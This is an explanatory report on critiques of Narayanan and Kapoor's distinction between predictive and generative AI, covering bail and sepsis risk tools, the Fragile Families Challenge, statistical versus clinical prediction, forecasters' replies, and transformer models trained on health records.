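# Criticisms of Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between predictive and generative AI

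## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by predictive and generative AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who began working together at Princeton University, where Narayanan was a professor and Kapoor, a former Facebook engineer, was a doctoral student. In *AI Snake Oil*, a book for general readers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that "artificial intelligence" is a label for loosely related technologies, and that it is a mistake to judge them all together. The two kinds that matter most to their argument are generative AI, which they consider a real but overhyped advance, and predictive AI, which they consider mostly a failure. Predictive AI accounts for most of what they call snake oil, meaning AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers advertise. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expect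 AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, rather than suddenly. Reviewers objected to the book and forecasters to the essay, and much of the dispute is about whether the two kinds of AI will remain distinct.

### The definitions

Generative AI tools like ChatGPT produce content such as text, images, speech or code. Narayanan and Kapoor use "predictive AI" to mean AI that estimates what a person will do, or what will happen to them, so that an institution can make a decision about them.

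Their standard example is the bail risk score. After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and in most US jurisdictions a statistical score guides that decision. One such tool is Northpointe's COMPAS. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues including Narayanan, describes COMPAS as estimating whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again within two years.

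Wang and colleagues also give the strictest version of the definition. A system qualifies if it uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that individual. Weather and election forecasts don't qualify, which is easy to forget because people ordinarily call them predictions too. A model that forecasts elections well might still be of little use to a judge deciding about one defendant.

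The definition does not mention any particular technique. In his MIT talk *AI Snake Oil*, named after the book, Narayanan (2025) said that predictive AI applications share a logic of decision-making, and granted that a chatbot and a bank's credit score are both "forms of learning from data". One system could be both predictive and generative, because "predictive" describes a use and "generative" describes an output. For example, a bank would be using a generative model as predictive AI if it asked a chatbot whether a loan applicant would repay and acted on the answer.

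Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the distinction with an analogy. They imagine a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, bicycles and rockets. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. When rocketry makes a breakthrough, newspapers announce that vehicles have become faster, and customers call their car dealers to order one. The second half of the story is more important to their argument that progress in chatbots is no reason to expect progress in bail scores. The analogy supports this only if a chatbot cannot do a bail score's job, just as a rocket cannot do a car's, and their critics dispute that.

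### Three claims inside the distinction

The distinction bundles together claims about techniques, about records and about prospects, and the evidence for each is different.

In *AI Snake Oil*, a Princeton Engineering interview, Kapoor said that generative AI improves every year while predictive AI rests on "decades-old tools". According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, most of the about 50 applications that he, Narayanan and their co-authors had catalogued relied on simple models, and few used anything more complex. The simple models were chiefly regression, which fits a formula with a weight for each of a few hand-picked facts, such as a defendant's age or number of past offences. They found no use of transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, and attributed this lag largely to safety. These findings describe what institutions had chosen to install by a certain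 date, and those choices could change.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that generative AI has made "genuine and remarkable" progress, though its products remain unreliable, whereas predictive AI has mostly disappointed. The main support for this claim is a survey by Wang and colleagues, who read 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications that fitted their definition, and examined eight of the most consequential. They argued that all eight had the same seven flaws, including inaccuracy.

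One of their cases outside the eight is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the software company Epic released in 2017. Accuracy here means AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so guessing scores 0.5. Epic advertised an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. Part of the problem was that the model had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which reveals the answer in old records but comes too late to help at the bedside. Narayanan put the best AUCs for bail tools below 0.7. Wang and colleagues picked the eight cases in their survey for impact, and some of their evidence was partial or circumstantial. The survey is good evidence that high-stakes tools often fail, but weak evidence of how often predictive tools fail in general.

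Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish the two kinds of AI by their prospects. In the introduction to their book, excerpted in *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI* (Spike, 2024), they write that predictive AI "will likely never work" because human behaviour is inherently hard to predict. Before the book was published, Kapoor made a stronger claim to VentureBeat, that these tools cannot work whatever the model and however much data it has. Narayanan added in the same interview that rapid progress in one kind of AI "might not imply anything for the other".

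The absorption claim, as this report calls it, is that general-purpose models will come to do the work that institutions now give to predictive AI, which would make the distinction temporary. General-purpose models are generative models, usually large language models, that people can use for many tasks without building one for each. If the claim is right, the difference in techniques would disappear, because chatbots and bail scores would run on the same kind of model. The pessimism about predictive AI's prospects would also be wrong if the new systems were accurate enough. The records of existing tools, such as Epic's, would not change, but Epic's failure would be a poorer guide to how later systems will perform.

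### Why they think the limit is inherent

Narayanan and Kapoor summarise the third chapter of their book in *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, a post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept that weather prediction has improved steadily but argue that this progress cannot carry over to people's life outcomes, the success of books and films, or pandemics. Their pessimism therefore does not depend on the software being old.

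The reasoning is easiest to follow in *Limits to prediction* (2020), which Narayanan wrote with the sociologist Matthew Salganik for a Princeton course. They assume that hardware and algorithms pose no serious obstacle, because betting against the ingenuity of machine-learning researchers "seems unwise". They look for the limits in the world and in the data about it.

Weather is hard to predict mainly because tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. But tomorrow's weather follows from today's by a stable physical process, so finer measurement improves forecasts. Predicting a person's life is different. An accident or a lottery win can upend it after the prediction is made, and no dataset could have included that event beforehand. Other causes exist at the time but go unrecorded. For example, whether a tenant faces eviction depends partly on how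 aggressive the landlord is, which surveys of tenants do not track. The number of people to learn from is also limited.

Hit products are hard to predict partly because success brings attention, which brings more success, so an early and nearly random lead can decide the outcome. Epidemics are hard to predict partly because their patterns change. Narayanan and Salganik note that influenza models built on data from before 2020 may need adjusting because covid-19 changed how people respond to an outbreak.

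Narayanan and Kapoor present these as hypotheses. Some would hold up better than others given a better model and better data, because someone could in principle collect records on landlords but not on an accident that hasn't happened yet.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The main evidence that life outcomes are hard to predict is a contest that Salganik and others ran in 2017. Narayanan was one of the many co-authors of the results, published as *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). The contest used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the parents at the birth and again when the child was one, three, five and nine, and over the years had added interviews with teachers and the children, psychological tests and home visits. The study collected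 more data when the children were fifteen, and the organisers ran the contest before anyone outside the project had seen those data.

They gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship, eviction, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training. The teams received the true outcomes for half the families to train their models on, and the organisers withheld the rest for scoring. 160 teams made valid submissions, many using machine-learning methods designed purely for accuracy.

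The organisers scored each entry by R², which compares its squared errors with those from predicting the average for everyone. A score of zero means the entry did no better than predicting the average, and one means its predictions were perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The winning model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about a tenth smaller than the error from predicting the average.

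The complex methods looked even worse when compared with a simple baseline, a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best of the 160 entries beat this baseline only slightly, and many did worse than it. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The size of the error depended heavily on the family and little on the method.

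The contest's result is strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because so many teams tried that no one can blame it on a clumsy analyst. But Salganik and colleagues warn that it concerns six outcomes, one set of variables and one population, and that predictability probably varies elsewhere. The organisers withheld genetic and geographic data for privacy, and the outcomes were self-reported. The contest also took place years before anyone could have entered a large language model of the present kind. It is also not obvious what score should count as low. Narayanan and Salganik recall that the poor results surprised the sociologist, and that this surprise confused the computer scientist, who had no expectation of what the figures should be.

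### Irreducible error

Calling the limit inherent means that much of this error is irreducible, so it would remain even for the best possible predictor with the information available. Narayanan and Kapoor's book illustrates this with three defendants who have the same age, the same number of past offences and the same number of relatives with criminal records. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to complete the crime, but a tool that sees only the facts they share must give them all the same score.

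Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, state the idea exactly. Write *Y* for the outcome, *X* for the recorded facts about a person, and *f*(*X*) for the model's prediction. The average outcome among people with identical facts is E[*Y* | *X*], and the expected squared error splits in two:

$$E\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=E\big[(Y-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]+E\big[(E[Y\mid X]-f(X))^2\big]$$

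The first term on the right is irreducible error, the spread of outcomes among people who look the same in the data. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Reducing the irreducible error requires changing the task, for instance by recording more about each person. Learning error may then grow, because the model must fit more variables with the same number of cases.

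Lundberg and colleagues went back and interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades the winning model had badly misjudged. Charles (a pseudonym) had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term that the survey happened to measure, he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. Lola's average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04, thanks to a neighbour and relatives who looked after her while her mother was in trouble. A survey could have recorded Lola's helpers by the time she was nine, but it could not have recorded Charles's later move to the basement.

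Both errors count as irreducible under the definition, but Yan and Rahal (2024) object to this in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. They reserve the word for true randomness and class everything else, including missing or badly measured facts, as error that research may yet remove. Since no one can tell how much of today's error is truly random, they argue, no one can say how predictable a life will turn out to be. This weakens Kapoor's remark about any model and any amount of data. In the essay, he and Narayanan do use the term in the strong sense, for unavoidable error due to randomness in the phenomenon, though there they are supporting a claim about forecasting events such as elections. The contest cannot establish irreducible error in that sense. It does not cleanly measure the weaker sense either, since all 160 teams learned from the same 2,121 families and may have shared the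 same learning error. But Yan and Rahal's argument only leaves open the possibility of accurate predictions, so anyone who expects general-purpose models to make them still has to produce the results.

### The absorption claim in four steps

The argument that general-purpose models will make the distinction obsolete depends on four claims. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and people often treat evidence for an earlier claim as if it settled a later one.

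1. General-purpose models can do the tasks that institutions now give to predictive AI, such as scoring a defendant or a patient from a file.
2. They do these tasks better than the existing tools, including plain regression on a handful of variables.
3. They pass the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor call inherent. Beating a weak tool is not enough for this, since a model can improve on an R² of 0.05 and remain wrong about most of what makes one life differ from another.
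4. The added accuracy makes the resulting decisions sound. Wang and colleagues deny that this follows, because a decision can be a bad one even when the prediction is right, as when a high bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, itself makes reoffending more likely.

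## Objections from reviewers of AI Snake Oil

Reviewers mostly welcomed the distinction. The reviewer in LLRX's *Recognizing And Dealing With AI Snake Oil* (2025) thought it would correct the common mistake of seeing how fluent ChatGPT has become and concluding that an AI judge must be close. The economist Jason Furman, reviewing the book on Goodreads in November 2024, liked the vehicle analogy too, but complained that the book fails to compare AI with the alternatives, chiefly "flawed humans". The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's review, *Don’t throw the AI baby out with the data leakage bath water*, recommends the book but calls its thesis on predictive AI "too pessimistic". These critics accept that predictive and generative AI differ, but dispute how harshly Narayanan and Kapoor judge predictive AI.

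### Inzlicht's comparison with people

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, gives the fullest version of Furman's complaint in *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*. Somebody has to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, who leaves prison on parole and which of several hundred applicants gets a job, and he argues that these decisions unavoidably involve prediction.

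His second premise is that people make these decisions badly, since they are inconsistent and respond to things that don't matter, such as whether a candidate sweats or is overdressed. His third is that simple scoring rules do better. For example, a graduate school could mark each applicant out of ten on several criteria, give grades a weight of 25% and likability 15%, and admit those with the highest totals. Inzlicht thinks predictive AI applies the same idea faster and on a larger scale. He would like to see it used on Canada's asylum claims, which numbered over 260,000 in 2023 and take about four years to decide. He concludes that predictive AI should be judged against the human system it would replace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor judge it against perfection instead.

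Scarce resources can be allocated without a prediction about each person, which weakens the first premise. Wang and colleagues cite covid-19 vaccines in the United States, where early doses went to categories of people, such as healthcare workers and the old. Prediction helped to define the categories, since age strongly predicts the risk of death, but nobody ranked individuals by risk. Narayanan conceded part of Inzlicht's point in Marketplace's *Not all AI is, well, AI* (2025), saying that a bank that treated all applicants alike would probably go out of business. He would not extend this to hiring, where employers used to set minimum qualifications and then interview people. But interviewers also guess how applicants will do, and Inzlicht notes that unstructured interviews predict job performance less well than structured data do.

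The second premise is hardly in dispute. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary.

### Statistical rules against human judgment

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht reviews a century of research that supports the third premise. He begins with the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had held a job, and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

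Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the method 86%. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, and the method 51%. The method therefore did about as well as the better psychiatrist on each type of prediction. It also made a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

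Later reviews found a similar pattern. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared mechanical rules with clinicians on 136 predictions. The rules were better by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within about five points in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in less than 6%. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better than clinicians in 52%, about as well in 38% and worse in 10%. Inzlicht's statement that algorithms "consistently outperform" people is therefore a little strong, since they seldom do worse but do better only about half the time.

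Recht argues that rules win "almost by definition" once everyone agrees to score predictions on average. Let *x* stand for the recorded facts about a person, *n*ₓ for the number of people with those facts, *N* for the total number of people, and *q*ₓ for the share of people with facts *x* who go on to have the outcome. If *p*(*x*) is the prediction and *S* the scoring rule, the average score is

$$S_{\text{avg}}=\sum_{x}\frac{n_x}{N}\Big\{q_x\,S(p(x),1)+(1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big\}$$

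The only information about the individuals in this formula is *q*ₓ, the rate for people like them. A common choice for *S* is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. Under this score, the best prediction is *q*ₓ.

Inzlicht can be right that a statistical rule beats a judge while Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it predicts poorly. If ten defendants have identical files and police later rearrest three of them, predicting 0.3 for each gives an average Brier score of 0.21, and any other single number does worse (0.5 gives 0.25). A judge who sees only the files and gives identical files the same prediction cannot beat 0.21. A rule can reach that score by counting past cases, provided the future resembles the past. But the remaining error is irreducible, because nothing in the files distinguishes the three defendants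 police will rearrest from the other seven.

A judge might know something that is not in the file. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who made the classic case for statistical rules in 1954, imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. A person would notice the broken leg, which would not appear in a table of past Fridays. Meehl proposed counting how often people are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception.

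This research supports Inzlicht only up to a point. It concerns questions with a few possible answers, and Recht warns that rules become outdated as populations change, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Rules also do not always outperform human judgment. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes from the limited studies then available that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". But diagnosis concerns a patient's present condition, so this finding is only indirect evidence against rules for predicting behaviour.

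It is also doubtful that the case for simple rules extends to commercial products. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid in which COMPAS, the bail tool, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A linear formula with two variables did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. The formula's success supports Inzlicht's case for simple rules, but COMPAS's failure to outperform amateurs counts against the product. The amateurs were not judges, however, and Furman objects that the book ignores research showing that algorithms can improve bail decisions.

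### The health algorithm and the lotteries

Inzlicht's best example is a study of a health algorithm by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. The algorithm helped select patients for a programme for people at high medical risk, using their healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had lower costs on average because they faced barriers to care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The researchers traced the bias to its source, reformulated the algorithm and, in Inzlicht's account, effectively eliminated the problem. He doubts that anyone could do the same for a biased person. A 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, similarly argues that risk formulas are easier to improve than judges because they are more explicit and public, even if they are no fairer or more accurate.

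This advantage depends on outsiders being able to examine the tool. Wang and colleagues report that the public has no access to COMPAS's model or data, and that defendants could not correct errors in the criminal histories it used. They also draw the opposite lesson from Obermeyer's study, that even a perfect prediction of costs would have disadvantaged Black patients because cost was the wrong thing to predict. Fixing the tool required people to notice this and choose a different outcome to predict.

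Inzlicht is less fair about lotteries. He writes that Narayanan and Kapoor would replace prediction with them, and pictures a parole board drawing names from a hat, but he concedes in a footnote that they propose lotteries only after an initial selection. Wang and colleagues describe such a partial lottery as a random choice among applicants who pass a minimum standard, and suggest it for college places and research grants. They say it may not suit bail, where equal treatment matters more. Inzlicht grants that a lottery might improve research funding.

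The footnote then gives a better objection, that any initial selection requires some ability to predict. But the proposal requires only a modest ability. A college may be able to tell which applicants could not cope with the course but have no good way to rank the rest.

### Which flaws would better accuracy cure?

Wang and colleagues list seven flaws in predictive optimization, their strict version of predictive AI. Better accuracy would directly fix only one, which they call limits to prediction. They illustrate it with a proposal by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues to use predicted mortality in allocating hip and knee replacements. Withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth of patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. Nearly four in five decisions to withhold surgery would be mistakes, and a more accurate model would make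 fewer of them.

Accuracy helps with distribution shift only if someone measures it where the tool is used. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, another bail tool, on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Sometimes nobody can measure accuracy at all. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Inzlicht's asylum example has the same problem because a government never finds out what would have happened to the refugees it allowed to stay if it had sent them back.

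More accurate predictions would partly fix unequal performance between groups. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a calibrated score (one where 30% of the people given a 30% risk are rearrested, in both groups) cannot also wrongly flag the same share of people who would not be rearrested in each group. Perfect prediction would remove this conflict because it would wrongly flag nobody, but no one expects perfect prediction. Wang and colleagues also object that equal error rates would not change the conditions that made the groups' rearrest rates differ.

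People also adapt to being scored. Wang and colleagues discuss this under Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Defendants answer a COMPAS question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal. A model could be very accurate on old questionnaires and become less accurate once defendants learned which answer to give. Inzlicht replies that people game human judges too, and recalls a friend with perfect eyesight who wore glasses to a job interview to look smarter.

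Decisions would still be hard to contest if the tool were more accurate. There would be fewer mistakes to appeal, but each person wrongly detained would still need an explanation and a review, which would use up some of the savings that developers promise. Greater accuracy also doesn't fix a mismatch between what a tool predicts and what matters, as with healthcare costs. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would still not predict crime, because police do not arrest everyone who commits a crime and they watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

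The last flaw is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues mention a student who is likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city. Suppose this student's risk of dropping out is 90% with or without tutoring. A second student, who is failing a course, has a risk of 60%, which tutoring would cut to 20%. Even if these figures are exactly right, a college that has one tutor and ranks students by risk would assign the tutor to the first student, which would not reduce the risk. Tutoring the second student would prevent 0.4 dropouts on average. The college needs to know how much tutoring would change each student's risk, and finding that out usually takes an experiment or strong assumptions.

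The same gap weakens the research on rules and clinicians. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared only the accuracy of medical risk assessments, which does not show that patients would do better if doctors had to follow guidelines.

Inzlicht could fairly answer that people have most of these flaws too. A judge who sets high bail can also make reoffending more likely, and a manager can also reward the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues mainly test the tools against their developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but a tool can fall short of those claims and still be better than a parole board. They allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, either left the flaws in place or caused other serious harm. So they accept that Inzlicht's comparison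 is relevant, but they want developers to prove the case for each tool, while he presumes that AI will usually do better than people.

### Control, and the word "AI"

Another objection is that sorting AI by whether it works leaves out who controls it and for what purpose. The New Republic's reviewer, in *AI Scams Are the Point*, finds the book convincing on the failures of predictive AI but naive about the institutions that buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the demand largely to underfunded or failing institutions with misguided incentives. The reviewer replies that police departments and border authorities are well funded and working as intended, and may want such tools for surveillance and social control whether or not the predictions are right, in which case telling them that a tool is inaccurate would change little.

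The objection that the book treats working AI as good AI does not dispute the technical distinction, but it limits how the distinction can be used. The objection is not quite true, since Narayanan and Kapoor rate facial recognition as relatively accurate and also harmful. *Against Predictive Optimization* deliberately omits structural objections because the officials who deploy a tool can dismiss them as beyond their control.

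In *Review of AI Snake Oil* (2026), the independent researcher Simon Boulter says he thinks "AI" has become a "plastic word", the writer Uwe Pörksen's term for an everyday word that passes through science and returns with an air of authority but no precise meaning. Boulter calls the division into predictive and generative AI important. His main complaint is that the book neglects how AI may discourage critical thinking.

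### Whether the reviewers make the absorption claim

"Prediction" is also ambiguous. An article quoted in Slashdot's *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* treats writing and drawing as prediction tasks, and a chatbot produces text by predicting the next word. But this ability does not by itself show that a model can predict whether someone will be rearrested.

None of these reviewers argues that general-purpose models will take over the work of predictive AI. Furman comes closest, saying that he is less sceptical than Narayanan and Kapoor about progress in AI, though without strong convictions. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed health records, which gives statistical rules more information to use, but he does not predict that the models will replace the rules. He and Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies statistical reasoning, also co-wrote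 a paper on automated decisions with Narayanan and Kapoor (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The claim that general-purpose models will absorb predictive AI comes from forecasters who were answering the later essay, chiefly the *AI 2027* group, which wrote a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

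## Whether general-purpose models make older prediction tools obsolete

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the record of predictive AI to argue that all kinds of AI will spread slowly where mistakes could cause serious harm. They think most predictive tools still use decades-old statistical methods mainly for safety, because the behavior of more complex models is harder to foresee. Their example is Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, slows adoption further. They expect these "speed limits" to persist.

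The sepsis tool is an odd example of caution, because hospitals were already using it when researchers found out how badly it performed. It does show why hospitals should be careful with complex models. Institutions may also stick with regression for reasons other than safety. In the Fragile Families Challenge, complex methods barely beat a regression on four variables, and an institution that expects so small a gain has little reason to pay for a transformer, even a safe one.

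### The "relic" reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. To get a sepsis tool in the 2010s, a hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the tool to its systems, and train its doctors. A doctor can now get a chatbot's opinion by typing in a treatment plan and asking whether anything is missing.

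They cite surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. They therefore call the evidence from recidivism scores and sepsis alarms "a relic of the 2010s AI debate", from a time when such tools were among the few promising uses of AI.

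In a later post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

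*2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported that only 66% of the physicians in the AMA's 2024 survey used AI for any purpose, so it is unlikely that 76% of all doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

By 2026 the total share of doctors using AI had reached 81%, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, though TechTarget gives 72% for the same year's survey. In the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, the most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by writing care plans and notes, at 30%. "Assistive diagnosis", which seems to be the category behind the earlier 12% figure, had risen to 17%. The AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report* lists 1,183 answers to this question in 2024 and 1,342 in 2026, enough that a five-point rise is more than sampling noise. Doctors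 have taken up AI quickly, as the *AI 2027* group expected, but they use it mostly for reading and paperwork, as Narayanan and Kapoor said.

None of this shows chatbots performing the tasks of predictive AI. A diagnosis concerns what a patient has now, so a doctor can ask for a second opinion on it without asking for a prediction.

### Whether the reply needs the distinction

The AI Futures Project's reply relies on a distinction much like the one between predictive and generative AI, which it does not attack by name. It argues that the tools of the 2010s were "linear predictors very different from the language models of today", so their slow spread is a poor guide to how chatbots will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in their book, where they used a vehicle analogy to warn against judging unlike technologies together. But in the essay they draw a conclusion about all AI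 from a survey of one kind. That survey could hardly have picked up the other kind, such as a doctor privately consulting a chatbot, because Wang and colleagues were looking for systems that institutions use to make decisions about people.

The best defence of the essay is that its argument concerns the stakes of a task, whatever the technique. A hospital that hesitates to use a regression model has more reason to hesitate over a language model, which is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention two failures of generative AI that testing should have caught: an early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, and Google had seemingly never tried its Gemini image generator on historical figures. Predictive and generative AI both need safety tests before use, however much they differ. This defence works better for an institution's official decisions than for doctors who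 use chatbots without asking permission.

The *AI 2027* group can also be defended against the charge of using a distinction while predicting its end. General-purpose models could become more important than older prediction tools without replacing them. The group concedes that there are "still no good AI-based sepsis prediction tools". That may be too harsh, since McDonald (2024), in *Pyjama time, generative AI*, reports that UC San Diego Health reduced sepsis deaths by 20% over two years while using an AI predictor in its emergency departments. On this reading, predictive AI stops mattering much to the future of AI, but the classification survives. Predictive AI would still matter to defendants, because judges would keep consulting risk scores even if lawyers used chatbots.

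Readers have to infer the absorption claim from two other passages. In one, the group writes that language models "might not be deciding how long you'll stay in prison yet", where "yet" suggests that they may do so later. The other is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve the next ones. The group expects this loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that "render all of their 'well it can't possibly do this' calculations moot". Taken literally, this would include the claim that no AI can predict who will reoffend, but the group never applies it to predictions about individuals.

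### What self-improvement could change

A more capable model would reduce learning error, the part of a prediction's error caused by poor learning from the available data. The AI Futures Project expects future systems to need fewer examples, and points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Learning from fewer examples would help most where data are scarce, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, whose teams learned from only 2,121 families. It would not remove errors caused by accidents that happen after the prediction is made.

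Such a system might also get more information about each person. The group notes that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day and asks how efficient a model must be to extract useful social knowledge from them. These conversations could contain details that surveys miss, such as a helpful neighbour or an aggressive landlord. But a court or an employer would need access to them, and improving the model would not settle whether that access should be allowed.

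Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer in AI as Normal Technology. They write that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the obstacles outside the system. They do not consider self-improvement the crux of the disagreement, although they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, but argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Transformers could therefore predict much better than older tools even though courts and hospitals do not use them, and finding out whether they do requires comparing the two.

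### Generative models trained on health records

Epic, the company behind the sepsis tool, has made such a comparison. Its employees wrote most of *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek et al., 2025), with co-authors at Microsoft and Yale, so the study is a vendor's assessment of its own product. It describes Comet, a family of transformers trained on the records of 118 million patients. Comet represents each diagnosis, prescription, test result or stretch of time as one or more symbols and learns to predict the next symbol, much as a chatbot's model does with text. To estimate a risk, the researchers have Comet generate many possible futures from a patient's history. If heart failure occurs in 6 out of 60 simulated futures, the estimated risk is 10%.

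Researchers tested the Comet models on 78 tasks against regression, boosted decision trees (which combine many small trees) and transformers, all trained separately for each task. Comet had no task-specific training but generally matched or beat the best of them. For predicting whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge, the largest Comet model had an AUC of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best alternative. This means that, given one patient who is readmitted and one who isn't, it assigns the higher risk to the readmitted patient about 77% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative.

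Comet did worse at predicting who would develop a disease for the first time. By AUC it beat the specialised models on only one disease in six. It won on all six by another measure, which reflects how many of the patients a model flags are real cases and how many real cases it finds, and which researchers often prefer for rare outcomes. The simulations themselves may be part of the problem. Fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any one of these diseases. With 60 independent simulations, a patient whose true risk is 1.5% has a probability of

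$$(1-0.015)^{60}\approx 0.40$$

of receiving an estimate of zero, the same as many patients at much lower risk. Waxler and colleagues suggest that generating more futures might help. They can't explain why Comet also lost on every diagnosis they tried to predict for patients with high cholesterol.

Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), again mostly Epic employees, report in *Curiosity-0826-4B* that a larger successor predicted readmission with an AUC of 0.799, against 0.772 for the previous model and 0.719 for a specialised one. The successor has about four times as many parameters, but it also receives blood pressure, weight and other data that the previous model lacked, so the gain is not due to size alone. It predicted new disease about as well as the previous model did, with five of the six AUCs rising by 0.2% to 1.9% and the one for asthma falling by 1.7%.

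Results from outside Epic are similar. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) includes a comparison, on data from a large urban medical centre, between XGBoost, a popular form of boosted decision trees, and a transformer trained to predict the next event. The AUCs were:

| Outcome | XGBoost | Next-event transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Length of stay | 0.773 | 0.842 |
| Death | 0.875 | 0.938 |
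| Fatty liver disease | 0.681 | 0.713 |
| Heart attack | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Stroke | 0.872 | 0.849 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.650 | 0.624 |

Only one of the transformer's three losses, the one on stroke, is clearly larger than the reported uncertainty. Another transformer in the same comparison, trained with a different objective, beat XGBoost on everything except stroke.

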